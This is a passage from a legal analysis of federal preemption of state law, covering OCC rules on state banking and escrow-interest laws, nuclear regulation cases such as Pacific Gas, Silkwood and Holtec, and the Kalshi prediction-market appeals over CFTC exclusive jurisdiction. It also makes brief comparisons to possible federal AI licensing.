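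In *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (2012), Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia, Carolina Reid and Alan White compared loans from exempted lenders with loans from lenders still under state law, before and after the exemption, in states with strong and weak laws. They found that the exempted lenders' loans became riskier relative to the others in states where the laws had been strong.

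*Partial Deregulation and Competition* (2019), by Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar, found that national banks made more loans with prepayment penalties after the exemption. These penalties charge borrowers for paying off a mortgage early, and many state laws restricted them. Where national banks were strong competitors, lenders still under state law responded by offering loans with risky features that those laws did not restrict, such as letting borrowers put off repaying the principal. Exempting some firms from a state law can therefore weaken protection for customers of firms that must still follow it.

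Neither study is a true experiment, because banks choose their charters, and national banks may have differed from other lenders in ways that mattered more as the boom went on. Comparing across states removes only part of this problem. The results also do not show that the exemption caused the crisis, because many of the riskiest loans came from lenders the OCC did not supervise. Hawke was partly right about that, but the studies count against his further suggestion that state laws had nothing to add for national banks.

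### Congress's repair: Dodd-Frank

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, rewrote the rules on national banks and state law. It made several changes for state consumer financial laws, meaning laws that directly regulate the terms of consumers' loans and accounts:

- **A statutory test.** A state law gives way only if it discriminates against national banks, if some other federal law displaces it, or if it fails the test from *Barnett*. Congress also ruled out field preemption.
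- **Limits on the OCC.** The agency must decide case by case, and its decision can cover other states' laws only if their terms are equivalent. It must consult the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) before finding them equivalent, have substantial evidence for its conclusion, and review its decisions periodically. Courts owe those decisions no strong deference, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Round Two in Cantero* (2026) notes.
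- **Subsidiaries.** State law applies to a national bank's subsidiaries, affiliates and agents unless they have national charters themselves. This reversed *Watters*.
- **Lawsuits.** The U.S. Code now provides, "in accordance with" *Cuomo*, that the limits on visitation do not stop an attorney general from suing a national bank.

Congress also let state attorneys general sue national banks for breaking regulations that the CFPB has issued under the Act's consumer protection title. They cannot sue national banks directly under that title's general ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, although they can sue most other financial firms under it. A bank can hardly argue that federal law displaces a suit to enforce a federal rule. But the state can enforce only what the CFPB's rules require, and its power shrinks if the agency repeals them.

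### How much interference is too much: *Cantero*

Mortgage lenders often require borrowers to pay property tax and insurance in instalments, and hold the money in an escrow account until the bills are due. New York requires lenders to pay at least 2% interest on this money. Bank of America did not pay it, and its borrowers sued.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, first ruled for the bank. It reasoned that the state law "would exert control over" a national bank's power to create and fund escrow accounts, but did not consider how much control. In *Cantero v. Bank of America, N.A.* (2024) the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach, because Dodd-Frank preempts a state law only if it interferes significantly. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion required "a practical assessment of the nature and degree of the interference" but gave no formula. Courts were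 to compare the state law with the ones in *Barnett* and six earlier cases.

| State law | Did it apply to federally chartered lenders? |
|---|---|
| Florida's ban on banks selling insurance (*Barnett*, 1996) | No; Congress had allowed sales in small towns |
| California's limits on demanding full repayment when a borrower sells the home (1982) | No; a federal regulation left the choice to the lender |
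| New York's ban on using the word "saving" in bank advertising (1954) | No; banks could not promote a service Congress had authorised |
| California's fast-track seizure of dormant accounts (1923) | No; it burdened deposits in an unusual way |
| Kentucky's more conventional dormant-account law (1944) | Yes |
| Massachusetts's limits on certain transfers of property (1896) | Yes; they bound everyone equally |
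| Kentucky's tax on bank shares (1869) | Yes |

An interest requirement falls between these groups. It applies specifically to mortgage lending, unlike the Massachusetts law, but it does not forbid a bank to do anything Congress has authorised.

Appeals courts have therefore disagreed. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld California's interest law, relying on its own 2018 decision. The First Circuit upheld Rhode Island's in September 2025. It read the insurance, advertising and home-sale cases as involving direct conflicts with federal law, and found no such conflict in a duty to pay interest. On 20 April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Rule on Interest-on-Escrow Preemption* (2026).

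On 5 May the Second Circuit ruled for Bank of America again, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second Circuit Reaffirms Preemption of New York's Mortgage Escrow Interest Law* (2026). This time the majority found New York's law similar to laws the Supreme Court had struck down, and held that the bank did not have to prove practical harm.

Judge Myrna Pérez dissented, relying on another federal statute that requires lenders to pay interest on some mandatory escrow accounts "as prescribed by" applicable state or federal law (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Second Circuit on Remand in Cantero*, 2026). She argued that Congress would hardly have written this if it thought modest interest requirements crippled mortgage lending. The OCC answers that the provision covers many kinds of lender, so its mention of state law may be meant only for those that states regulate. The dissent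 seems stronger insofar as the provision doesn't limit its mention of state law to those lenders, although it covers only some escrow accounts.

### The OCC's return to preemption

Ten days after the Second Circuit's decision, the OCC issued two rules it had proposed in December 2025. The first declares that a national bank may decide whether to pay interest on escrow accounts. The second, OCC's *Preemption Determination* (2026), concludes that federal law displaces New York's law and 13 equivalent ones, including those of Guam and the U.S. Virgin Islands. Both took effect on 18 June.

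The two rules work together. The OCC relies heavily on the 1982 case about home sales, in which a federal regulation had given lenders a choice and California had taken it away. The agency has now written banks' choice about interest into a regulation, which makes the dispute over state escrow laws more like that case. It maintains that banks always had this power and that the state laws would be preempted even without the regulation. But if courts accept this approach, Dodd-Frank's limits will be much weaker, because the OCC could create a conflict with a state law by first declaring that banks are free to do what that law forbids.

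Mazda lost with a similar argument in *Williamson*, the seat-belt case. Banks start from a better position, because under *Barnett* a power granted to a national bank ordinarily displaces contrary state law.

The OCC also took a narrow view of the evidence it needed. Opponents complained that it had not shown that paying interest would cost banks money overall. The agency replied that preemption is fundamentally a legal question, and that a test based on financial harm would vary with a bank's size and the state of the economy. Some evidence did support its policy, though the agency did not rely on it. One commenter had studied Iowa's repeal of its interest requirement and found that, before the repeal, lenders had passed most of the cost to borrowers through higher fees. For lower-income borrowers, the extra fees had exceeded the interest. If the same is true in New York, its law may help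 homeowners less than it appears to. That would be a reason for New York to repeal the law, but it would not show that the law interferes with banking.

Finkelstein (2026), in *States sue OCC over mortgage escrow interest pre-emption*, reported in August that ten states had asked a federal court to halt the rules. Critics accuse the OCC of reviving an approach that Congress curtailed after the financial crisis, according to Sanneh (2026), in *OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court*. *OCC Proposals Confirm Federal Preemption of State Interest-on-Escrow Laws*, a law firm's note on Mondaq, also saw signs of a return to the agency's more aggressive stance of the early 2000s, and welcomed them.

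The Supreme Court may soon settle the escrow question, as both the New York borrowers and the bank that lost in the Ninth Circuit have asked it to. Law360's *Justices Seek Trump Admin's Views In Escrow-Interest Fight* reports that the justices have asked for the administration's view, which will presumably match that of its own OCC.

The agency has also turned to laws that have little to do with lending. In a letter on 29 October 2026, it urged California's Air Resources Board to exempt national banks from two climate disclosure laws, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Urges California to Exempt National Banks from Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). The agency argued that applying the laws to banks "may well run afoul of" the rules on preemption and visitation. The letter does not by itself displace either law, but Law360's *OCC Has 'Serious' Concerns On Calif. Climate-Disclosure Law* interpreted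 it as a signal that the agency might use its formal powers.

California's laws apply to large companies of every kind, so they resemble the general laws that national banks have always had to obey. The OCC's argument about visitation may be stronger. The requirements that *Watters* displaced included annual financial reports to a state regulator, and a state that demands regular reports looks more like a supervisor than a litigant. California can answer that it wants the information for the public, not to supervise banks. *Cuomo* did not decide whether that difference is enough.

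## Nuclear power: a federal licence over a catastrophic risk

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a nuclear power plant is safe enough to build and run, much as the OCC alone supervises national banks. States may not add radiation safety rules of their own. But they still have a say in whether a plant gets built, and people injured by radiation can claim compensation under state law.

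### What Congress left to the states

Until 1954 nuclear technology was a federal monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies use it under federal licences, which the NRC now issues. States kept their usual powers over electricity companies, including the power to decide whether an area needs a new plant, what the plant may charge and which land it may occupy.

The Act does not expressly bar state safety rules, but courts have inferred a bar, largely from how Congress divided regulation between the federal government and the states in 1959. Congress also included a savings clause for state regulation "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards", so a state's reasons matter. A state may refuse a reactor because the electricity would cost too much, but not because the reactor might leak.

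The 1959 law also let the NRC's predecessor hand over part of its licensing to states by agreement. Most states have signed such an agreement, which lets them license many of the radioactive materials used within their borders, such as those in hospitals and industrial gauges. The federal agency must first find that the state's programme is adequate and compatible with its own, and it can end the agreement later.

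Under an agreement with a state, the NRC keeps authority over reactors, imports and exports, disposal at sea, and any waste it considers too hazardous to dispose of without a federal licence. It also keeps authority over plutonium and similar materials in amounts large enough to sustain a chain reaction. Federal officials had told Congress that the safety questions were too complex for any state to handle in the foreseeable future. An agreement therefore gives a state real licensing work, but little freedom to disagree with the NRC about how much radiation is safe.

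### California's moratorium: *Pacific Gas*

In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of high-level radioactive waste. Two utilities sued. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the moratorium in *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), usually called *Pacific Gas*.

Justice Byron White wrote that the federal government had occupied "the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", apart from limited powers it had given to states. A moratorium based on safety would therefore have failed, but California gave an economic reason for its moratorium. Without a place to dispose of nuclear waste, spent fuel could pile up until reactors had to shut down, leaving customers to pay for plants that produced no power.

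The utilities called this a pretext. They pointed to other California nuclear laws that were more plainly about safety, and to a ballot measure that had led to the moratorium. White answered that those laws were not before the Court and that the ballot measure had not passed. He also thought it pointless to search for the state's true motive, since a state that wanted no nuclear plants could refuse each one on economic grounds anyway.

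The utilities also argued that the moratorium frustrated Congress's aim of promoting nuclear power. The Court agreed that this was a primary aim of the Act, but held that Congress did not want it pursued "at all costs" and had left states to judge the economics.

Justices Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but thought a state could refuse nuclear plants even out of fear of an accident, because deciding whether to build a plant is different from deciding how to build it safely. Their distinction explains the outcome better than the search for an economic purpose does, though the majority did not adopt it.

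### Whether a legislature's motive matters

When a rule depends on a law's purpose, legislators benefit from choosing their words carefully, but Vermont's did so too openly. The state had passed laws that made the future of the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant depend on the legislature's approval, citing reasons such as the state's energy needs. In the debates, one speaker had said, "Okay, let's find another word for safety". In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee LLC v. Shumlin* (2013), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that federal law displaced the approval requirements, because those responsible for the laws had consistently tried to hide a safety motive.

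The Supreme Court returned to the question in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019). A company wanted to mine a large uranium deposit in Virginia, where state law banned uranium mining. Federal law leaves mining on private land to the states, but the NRC regulates the later steps of extracting uranium from the ore and storing the radioactive waste. The company argued that Virginia had banned mining because it feared those later steps.

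Virginia won by six votes to three, but the six disagreed about the role of the state's motive. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by two others, wrote that judges should not read the savings clause as a reason to examine a state's purpose when the state regulates something the Act does not. He argued that legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and that searching for hidden motives would discourage open debate. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, also joined by two others, agreed that the ban survived but thought his warnings about motive went well beyond the case. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that a state may not use its power over mining to regulate the safety of milling indirectly.

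Gorsuch also had a practical concern that, if motive decided every case, courts could strike down one state's mining ban and uphold another state's identical ban. But if courts ignored motive altogether, a state could use any power it still has to override the NRC. Because neither group of three had a majority, lower courts have taken a middle course and look into motive only when a state law regulates an activity that Congress reserved to the NRC.

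### Effects on safety decisions: *English*

Federal law can override a state law even when the state's motive is acceptable. The Supreme Court added a second test in *English v. General Electric Co.* (1990). Vera English, a laboratory worker at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, had complained to the company and the NRC that others were leaving uranium contamination uncleaned. General Electric dismissed her after she left some contamination in place as proof. She sued under North Carolina law for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

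The justices unanimously let the claim proceed. They held that federal law displaces a state law with a "direct and substantial effect" on the decisions that builders and operators of nuclear facilities make about radiation safety levels. Liability for mistreating a whistleblower might lead a company to change some safety practices, but that effect was too indirect for federal law to displace the claim.

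Other claims have failed this test. In 2017 the Fourth Circuit rejected a suit by a glider pilot who was arrested after he flew close to a nuclear plant and its operator, Duke Energy, called the police. A federal court in Minnesota barred a disability claim by a worker whose employer suspected him of alcohol abuse, because NRC rules required the plant to be sure that staff with unescorted access were reliable. Both cases involved ordinary state laws with no nuclear purpose.

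### Indian Point: *Holtec*

Both tests applied in a dispute over the Indian Point plant on the Hudson River, north of New York City. Its last reactor closed in 2021. Holtec, the company dismantling the plant, planned to treat its contaminated water and release it into the river. Treatment cannot practically remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The plant had discharged millions of gallons of such water while it operated, and the estimated exposure from its releases was about a thousandth of the federal limit.

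Residents were alarmed, and in August 2023 New York made it illegal to discharge any radiological substance into the Hudson while dismantling a nuclear plant. The statute's findings mention property values and economic development but not health. Holtec sued in April 2024.

Judge Kenneth Karas ruled for the company in *Holtec International et al v. The State Of New York* in September 2025. He first considered motive, because the law regulated a kind of disposal that requires an NRC licence. The sponsors had repeatedly said the bill was about economic harm, though they admitted the harm would come from public fear of radiation. Karas called the question "a close call" but could not find that safety was the legislature's main purpose. New York's decision not to ban the same discharges from operating plants supports him, because the legislature explained that the economic benefits of a working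 plant had once made up for the harm.

New York lost on the *English* test. The statute forbade a disposal method that federal rules accept, so Holtec would have to choose another, such as evaporating the water, storing it in tanks, or mixing it with clay and shipping it elsewhere. The state replied that the alternatives were also safe. Karas answered that a state law fails the test if it directly and substantially affects the operator's safety decisions, even if it does not make the plant less safe.

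The ruling is easy to reconcile with *Pacific Gas* because California was deciding whether it wanted more plants, whereas New York was telling an existing licence holder what to do with radioactive water. But Karas's reasoning could apply too broadly. He relied partly on the work Holtec would have to do to investigate other disposal methods and check that they met NRC rules. A weight limit on local roads might create similar work for a plant that moves its waste by truck, even though the limit isn't a radiation safety rule.

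New York appealed in October 2025. On 23 June 2026, Engineering News-Record's *Holtec's Indian Point Nuclear Plant Cleanup Awaits Crucial Water Release Verdict* reported that the Second Circuit would soon hear the case. The day after Karas's ruling, Holtec had told a local oversight board that it was in no rush to discharge the water, according to the Peekskill Herald's *Legislators, officials, residents react to talk of nuclear expansion at Indian Point*.

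Holtec has had less success in Massachusetts, where it is dismantling the Pilgrim plant. The state's environmental regulator blocked Holtec's plan to release up to 1.1 million gallons of treated water into Cape Cod Bay (Haeffner 2026, *MassDEP Blocks Holtec's Plan to Discharge Industrial Wastewater into Cape Cod Bay*), and the company lost an appeal (Barnes 2026, *Pilgrim nuclear plant loses appeal on releasing radioactive water*). Massachusetts relied on a general law that keeps industrial waste out of protected coastal waters, so it can defend its motive better than New York can. But the effect on Holtec is much the same, and if the Second Circuit upholds Karas's ruling, the company could cite it in any challenge in federal court.

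### Punishment after the harm: *Silkwood*

Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel for reactors. Over three days in November 1974, monitors found plutonium on her body, and a company team then found it in her apartment. Many of her belongings had to be destroyed. She died in a car accident a few days later, and her father sued Kerr-McGee under Oklahoma law.

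Nobody established how the plutonium reached her home. Kerr-McGee accused Silkwood of taking it to embarrass the company, but the jury rejected this and found that the company had negligently let it escape. Federal investigators had found only one violation in the incident, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples. The jury nevertheless awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

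An appeals court threw out both the punitive damages and the $500,000 for personal injury. It held that Oklahoma's workers' compensation law governed the injury and that federal law barred punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling on punitive damages by five votes to four in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984).

Kerr-McGee had a strong argument, since Oklahoma could not have written a rule on containing plutonium and a $10 million penalty influences a company at least as much as a rule does. Justice White admitted the tension but concluded that Congress had accepted it. Congress had provided no federal compensation for people hurt by radiation, and he found it hard to believe that Congress would remove their only remedy without saying so. It had also designed an insurance scheme on the assumption that state lawsuits would continue. Federal law would therefore displace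 an award only if the award irreconcilably conflicted with a federal standard or frustrated a federal objective. The NRC's power to fine the company created no such conflict, because Kerr-McGee could pay both the fine and the award.

The dissenters objected that Congress had barred states from regulating nuclear safety because they lacked technical expertise, and that a jury has even less. That policy argument is hard to answer, but White's reading of what Congress did is better because he could cite committee reports that directly discussed state lawsuits.

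The Court left Kerr-McGee free to argue that $10 million was excessive. The company settled in 1986 for $1.38 million without admitting liability.

### Insurance and capped liability: Price-Anderson

The insurance scheme White relied on was the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private companies had hesitated to enter the nuclear industry because one accident could bankrupt them. Congress answered with three layers:

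1. A plant operator could be required to obtain up to $60 million of private cover.
2. The government would pay the next $500 million of claims.
3. Nobody would owe anything above that total of $560 million for a single accident.

State law decided who was liable and for how much, until the claims threatened to exceed the available money. In 1966 Congress considered replacing state lawsuits with a federal right to sue, but decided against it. Instead, it let the government require operators to give up certain defences after a serious accident, including the argument that they had not been at fault. This would make it easier for injured people to win, in exchange for a limit on what they could collect.

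Congress has since replaced most of the government's share with a pool funded by the reactor operators, each of which must contribute after an accident at any plant. Total cover now exceeds $16 billion. Since 1988, claims over a nuclear incident have arisen under federal law and can be moved to federal court, but judges still decide them under the law of the state where the incident happened, except where that law is inconsistent with the Act. Congress also barred punitive damages in cases where the government would have to cover the company's liability. Silkwood's father did not face these limits, because in 1974 the scheme did not cover plants like Kerr-McGee's.

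### How much room is left for compensation

In litigation over the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the Third Circuit held in 1995 that federal radiation limits, not state law, set the standard of care. A neighbour had to show that the plant had released more radiation than those limits allowed. Other appeals courts have agreed. Such a suit is close to a parallel claim, so a jury cannot decide, as the *Silkwood* jury in effect could, that the federal rule was too lax.

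State lawsuits do not necessarily survive a licence from an expert agency just because the danger is grave and Congress has provided no other remedy. In *Riegel*, the heart catheter case, Ginsburg made nearly the same argument as White had in *Silkwood*, but lost because the device statute had an express preemption clause. The Atomic Energy Act had none, and Congress had discussed state lawsuits at length when it wrote the insurance scheme. If Congress created a licence for AI models and wrote nothing about lawsuits, injured people could cite *Silkwood*, but they would lack committee reports like those that helped decide it.

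## Prediction markets: exclusive jurisdiction against state gambling law

Kalshi, a New York company, runs an exchange where people trade on the outcomes of football games, elections and other events. Several states have told it to stop offering sports contracts to their residents without a gambling licence. Kalshi answers that only the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees markets in futures and similar financial contracts, may regulate its exchange.

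Kalshi relies on exclusive jurisdiction, the defence that won the grain warehouses most of their case in *Rice*. It does not argue that a federal official examined its sports contracts and found them harmless. Four federal appeals courts ruled on the exclusive jurisdiction defence in 2026, one for Kalshi and three for the states. They disagreed mainly about whether a contract on a football game falls within the subject that Congress gave the CFTC.

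### Event contracts and self-certification

An event contract pays out if a stated event happens, such as an earthquake striking a certain city on a certain date. The price moves as traders change their minds about how likely the event is. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 30 cents, traders think the event has roughly a 30% chance. A business that would lose money in an earthquake can use the contract as a kind of insurance, and anyone else can use it to bet.

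In 2020, after a nine-month review, the CFTC made Kalshi a "designated contract market", the legal term for a federally regulated futures exchange. But a designated exchange can list new contracts without permission, one business day after certifying in writing that they comply with the Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's rules. The CFTC can later review certain kinds of contract for 90 days and ban them. It has never done so for Kalshi's sports contracts.

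The government therefore examined the exchange but not the product, much as it charters a national bank without approving each loan. Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi's Contracts, CFTC Action Draw Scrutiny in Maryland Appeal* (2026) reports that Kalshi's lawyer told an appeals court in May that the process was meant to be passive. InGame reports that Judge Stephanie Thacker replied, "Passive regulation sounds like you're not being regulated".

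Kalshi began listing sports contracts in January 2025, a month after a competitor did. Its users can trade on who will win a game, by how many points, and whether a particular player will score. They can also combine several predictions for a larger payout. Sports accounted for more than 90% of Kalshi's trades in 2025, and the company advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states". A recent funding round valued the company at $40 billion (Raymond 2026, *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*).

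State-licensed sportsbooks sell nearly identical bets under much stricter rules. Nearly 40 states had legalised some form of sports betting by July 2025, and many of them tax it to fund public programmes and regulate it to limit addiction. States also restrict who may bet and on what, such as through Maryland's minimum age of 21 for sports betting and New Jersey's ban on bets on its own college teams. In the spring of 2025, regulators in Nevada, New Jersey and Maryland each ordered Kalshi to stop, and Kalshi sued all three states in federal court.

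### "Exclusive jurisdiction" over "swaps"

Congress first regulated grain futures exchanges in 1922. In 1974 it created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and gave it "exclusive jurisdiction" over trading on designated exchanges. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added "swaps" to that jurisdiction.

In finance, a swap usually means an agreement to exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. The legal definition is much wider and includes any contract under which payment depends on whether an event occurs, if the event is "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

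Two savings clauses follow the grant of jurisdiction:

- **State regulators.** "Except as hereinabove provided", the section does not limit the authority of state regulators. The exception refers back to the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction.
- **State courts.** The section does not limit the jurisdiction of federal or state courts. This clause contains no exception.

Congress also anticipated that people might use event contracts to gamble. A provision known as the special rule allows the CFTC to ban event contracts that it finds contrary to the public interest if they involve terrorism, assassination, war, "gaming" or activity that is illegal under state or federal law. The CFTC soon went further and adopted Rule 40.11, under which exchanges "shall not list" such contracts. Rule 40.11 was still in force when the appeals courts ruled.

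For Kalshi's defence to succeed, its sports contracts must be swaps traded on a designated exchange, the CFTC's jurisdiction must exclude the states, and a state gambling law must count as regulation of the swaps. Nobody disputes that Kalshi trades the contracts on a designated exchange.

### Four appeals rulings

| State | Date and vote in 2026 | Are sports contracts swaps? | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
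| New Jersey | 6 April, 2–1 | Yes | Kalshi |
| Nevada | 28 August, 3–0 | No | State |
| Ohio and Tennessee | 25 September | No | States |
| Maryland | 17 November, 2–1 | No majority answer | State |

All four rulings concern preliminary injunctions, which are temporary orders that a court can issue before it decides a case. Kalshi had to show only that it had a good enough chance of winning, and the courts set different thresholds. In New Jersey it needed a "reasonable chance", which can be below 50%, while in Nevada it had to show that it was likely to succeed.

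#### New Jersey

Judge David Porter, writing for the majority in the Third Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty* (2026), read the definition of a swap literally. A contract on the result of a game is a swap, he reasoned, because the result can have economic consequences for sponsors, advertisers, television networks, teams and local communities. Since Kalshi traded the contract on a designated exchange, the CFTC had exclusive jurisdiction over it. He added that Congress had created the CFTC to replace a patchwork of state rules, and that New Jersey's ban would bring the patchwork back.

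Porter read the clause on state courts as preserving lawsuits under judge-made law, such as those for fraud or negligence. He also cited with approval an earlier decision holding that federal futures law does not displace states' general antifraud statutes. So even on his reading, a state could probably sue Kalshi for lying to customers, though it could not require a licence.

Judge Jane Roth dissented. She found Kalshi's offerings on a game between the Carolina Panthers and the Tampa Bay Buccaneers "virtually indistinguishable" from those of online sportsbooks. She conceded that a plain reading of the definition of a swap covered them. But the Act also bars ordinary people from entering into swaps anywhere except on a designated exchange. If a bet on a game is a swap, then everyone who bets at a state-licensed casino or with a neighbour on a ping-pong match is breaking federal law.

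Porter replied that Kalshi made no such claim and that federal agencies could narrow the definition by rule. This does not answer Roth's point, because it would mean that Congress outlawed Nevada's sportsbooks in 2010, apparently unnoticed, and left it to regulators to make them legal again.

#### Nevada

The judges in the Ninth Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026) also worried about the consequences of a wide definition. But Judge Ryan Nelson first agreed with Kalshi that the grant of "exclusive jurisdiction" expressly preempts state regulation of swaps on designated exchanges, although the grant does not mention preemption. He reasoned that "exclusive" means everyone else is excluded, and that the exception in the clause on state regulators would otherwise have no purpose. He also followed *Franklin*, the Puerto Rico debt case, in declining to apply any presumption in the state's favour.

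Kalshi lost because the judges decided that sports bets are not swaps. Nelson gave several reasons:

- People call a game an event, but do not usually call its result one. Dictionaries describe that use of the word as archaic or rare.
- An event must be inherently connected with an economic consequence. Almost anything has some economic effect eventually, so a looser test would exclude nothing.
- The rest of the definition mostly concerns financial matters such as interest rates and currencies.
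- Congress has legislated on gambling many times and has generally left it to the states. It would hardly have reversed this through a few general words in a law on Wall Street.

He based the last point on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency power of great economic or political importance. Americans bet almost $150 billion on sports in 2024.

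The argument about the word "event" is the weakest of these. Many people would call an underdog's victory an event, and Judge Kenneth Lee, who joined the ruling, admitted that reasonable people may disagree. The argument from consequences is much harder to answer.

Kalshi pointed out that, unlike a casino, it does not set the odds or profit when customers lose. Nelson replied that the definition of a swap excludes contracts with a few particular parties, such as a Federal Reserve Bank, but not contracts with a casino or sportsbook. He also noted that a Kalshi affiliate trades heavily on the exchange.

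The judges also relied on Rule 40.11. Kalshi had argued that the special rule proved Congress wanted the CFTC, not 50 states, to decide whether gaming contracts are acceptable. Nelson answered that the CFTC had decided, by banning them. He quoted a 2024 brief from Kalshi's suit against the CFTC for permission to list election contracts, in which Kalshi argued that "Congress did not want sports betting to be conducted on derivatives markets".

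The two halves of the opinion fit together awkwardly. Rule 40.11 bans gaming contracts based on an "excluded commodity", a category that covers certain events with economic consequences, but Nelson also held that Kalshi's sports contracts do not meet that definition. The Rule 40.11 argument works better as an alternative argument that, even if Kalshi is right that its contracts fall within the Act, the CFTC's own rule forbids them.

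A company might still object that only the CFTC may punish a breach of a CFTC rule, as the Court held in *Buckman* about fraud on the FDA. Nelson answered with an example in which Kalshi certifies a life insurance policy as a swap, on the theory that a death is an event with a financial consequence, and the CFTC does nothing. Nobody would think all 50 states had lost their power over that policy.

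Nelson sent the dispute over Kalshi's election contracts, which are also illegal in Nevada, back to the trial court. Kalshi has a better case on these contracts because an election has wider economic effects than one football game.

#### Ohio and Tennessee

One trial judge had refused to stop Ohio from enforcing its gambling laws, and another had barred Tennessee from doing so. Judge Julia Smith Gibbons's opinion in the Sixth Circuit's *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026) favoured both states on two independent grounds. It held that Kalshi had not shown that its sports contracts were swaps, and that even if they were, the Act did not displace the states' gambling laws, either expressly or by implication.

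The second ground gives states more protection than the Nevada ruling does. Under Nelson's reading, a state may not regulate anything that qualifies as a swap on a designated exchange, whereas under Gibbons's it may still enforce its gambling laws.

#### Maryland

The Fourth Circuit ruled for Maryland in a single sentence affirming the trial court, and each of the three judges wrote separately. Judge Roger Gregory did not decide whether the contracts were swaps, because he thought Maryland could enforce its gambling laws either way. In his view, the state shares authority "until Congress and the CFTC are clear" (Halvorsen, 2026, *Fourth Circuit backs Maryland against Kalshi in markets case*). Judge Thacker agreed with the result on a different ground. Judge DeAndrea Benjamin dissented because she considered the contracts swaps under the CFTC's sole authority.

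Kalshi said the ruling showed that its opponents had "no unified coherent legal argument", according to Raymond. Better Markets, an advocacy group that had filed a brief for Maryland, replied that three opinions did not make the question hard (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog praises 4th Circuit ruling against Kalshi on Maryland gambling law* (2026)). Kalshi is right that the judges who ruled for states disagree with one another, but that does not help it much, because it would have to defeat each of their arguments to win.

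### Gambling or trading on an exchange?

Kalshi's field preemption argument depends on how a court describes the field. New Jersey described it as sports gambling, while Porter described it as trading on a designated exchange.

The narrower description helps the company because Congress has taken charge of futures exchanges but not of gambling. A 1978 statute on horse racing declares that states should have the "primary responsibility" for deciding which forms of gambling are legal within their borders. If the field is trading on an exchange, federal law overrides a state gambling law whenever the state applies that law to an exchange, even though legislators did not write it with exchanges in mind.

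Roth agreed that the CFTC has sole charge of trading on designated exchanges, but thought this was too small a part of futures trading to show that Congress meant to displace state power over gambling. She also argued that Congress cannot have fully occupied a field if it left holes for states through savings clauses. But Congress left states room for lawsuits over radiation injuries, and nuclear safety is still closed to state regulators.

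Nelson accepted something close to Porter's description of the field, agreeing that states cannot regulate swaps on designated exchanges. But he also considered what the state law targets. Nevada's law targets unlicensed sports betting, which Congress has not barred states from regulating. In his view, Porter's conclusion about the field depended entirely on Porter's earlier finding that the contracts were swaps.

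That seems right, so the statute's definition of a swap matters more than what the field is called. If the contracts are swaps, a state ban on them directly controls what may be traded on an exchange, and Kalshi's argument is strong. If they are bets, it makes little difference that Kalshi sells them on an exchange.

The same dispute could easily arise over AI. Suppose Congress gave a federal office exclusive jurisdiction over "AI models" offered by registered developers, and a state fined one of those developers because its chatbot practised therapy without a licence. The developer would describe the field as AI models, and the state would describe it as the licensing of therapists. A judge who reasoned like Porter would probably ask only whether the chatbot was an AI model. A judge who reasoned like Nelson would also ask whether Congress could have meant to take over the licensing of health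 professions in a law about software.

### Could Kalshi obey both sets of rules?

CFTC rules require an exchange to give traders "impartial access" to its markets. Kalshi argued that shutting out people in Nevada would break this requirement, and that it therefore could not obey both federal and state law.

The Ninth Circuit judges disagreed. State-licensed betting companies already use geofencing, which blocks users by location, and Kalshi had not explained why doing the same would violate the rule. The trial judge had found no evidence that the CFTC would punish an exchange for following state law. In September 2025 the CFTC had warned exchanges to plan for state enforcement, including how they would close out existing contracts.

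Roth had reached the same conclusion about New Jersey. She explained that the access rule was meant to stop exchanges from setting discriminatory membership standards, such as ones favouring the very rich. New Jersey's lawyer had told the judges that another company, Sporttrade, offered event contracts in the state while following both sets of rules.

In November the CFTC was pressing its exchanges to ease geographic restrictions, according to The Defiant's *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling* (2026). If the agency ordered exchanges to serve every state, Kalshi would have a much stronger impossibility argument than it had in August. States could reply that the CFTC has no authority to create a conflict over contracts that are not swaps. The OCC's 2026 rule on escrow interest raises a similar problem, because the OCC also wrote it while fighting state laws.

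### Which court decides

Kalshi sued Nevada, New Jersey and Maryland before they sued it, so federal judges heard its preemption argument. A state that sues first can usually keep the case in its own courts.

A company can ordinarily move a state's lawsuit to federal court only if the state's claim, and not just the company's defence, arises under federal law. If Nevada sues a company for running an unlicensed sports pool, its claim arises under Nevada law. The company's argument that federal law displaces Nevada's is a defence, even if the outcome depends on it. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied this principle to prediction markets and held that a preemption defence does not by itself allow a company to move a state's case to federal court.

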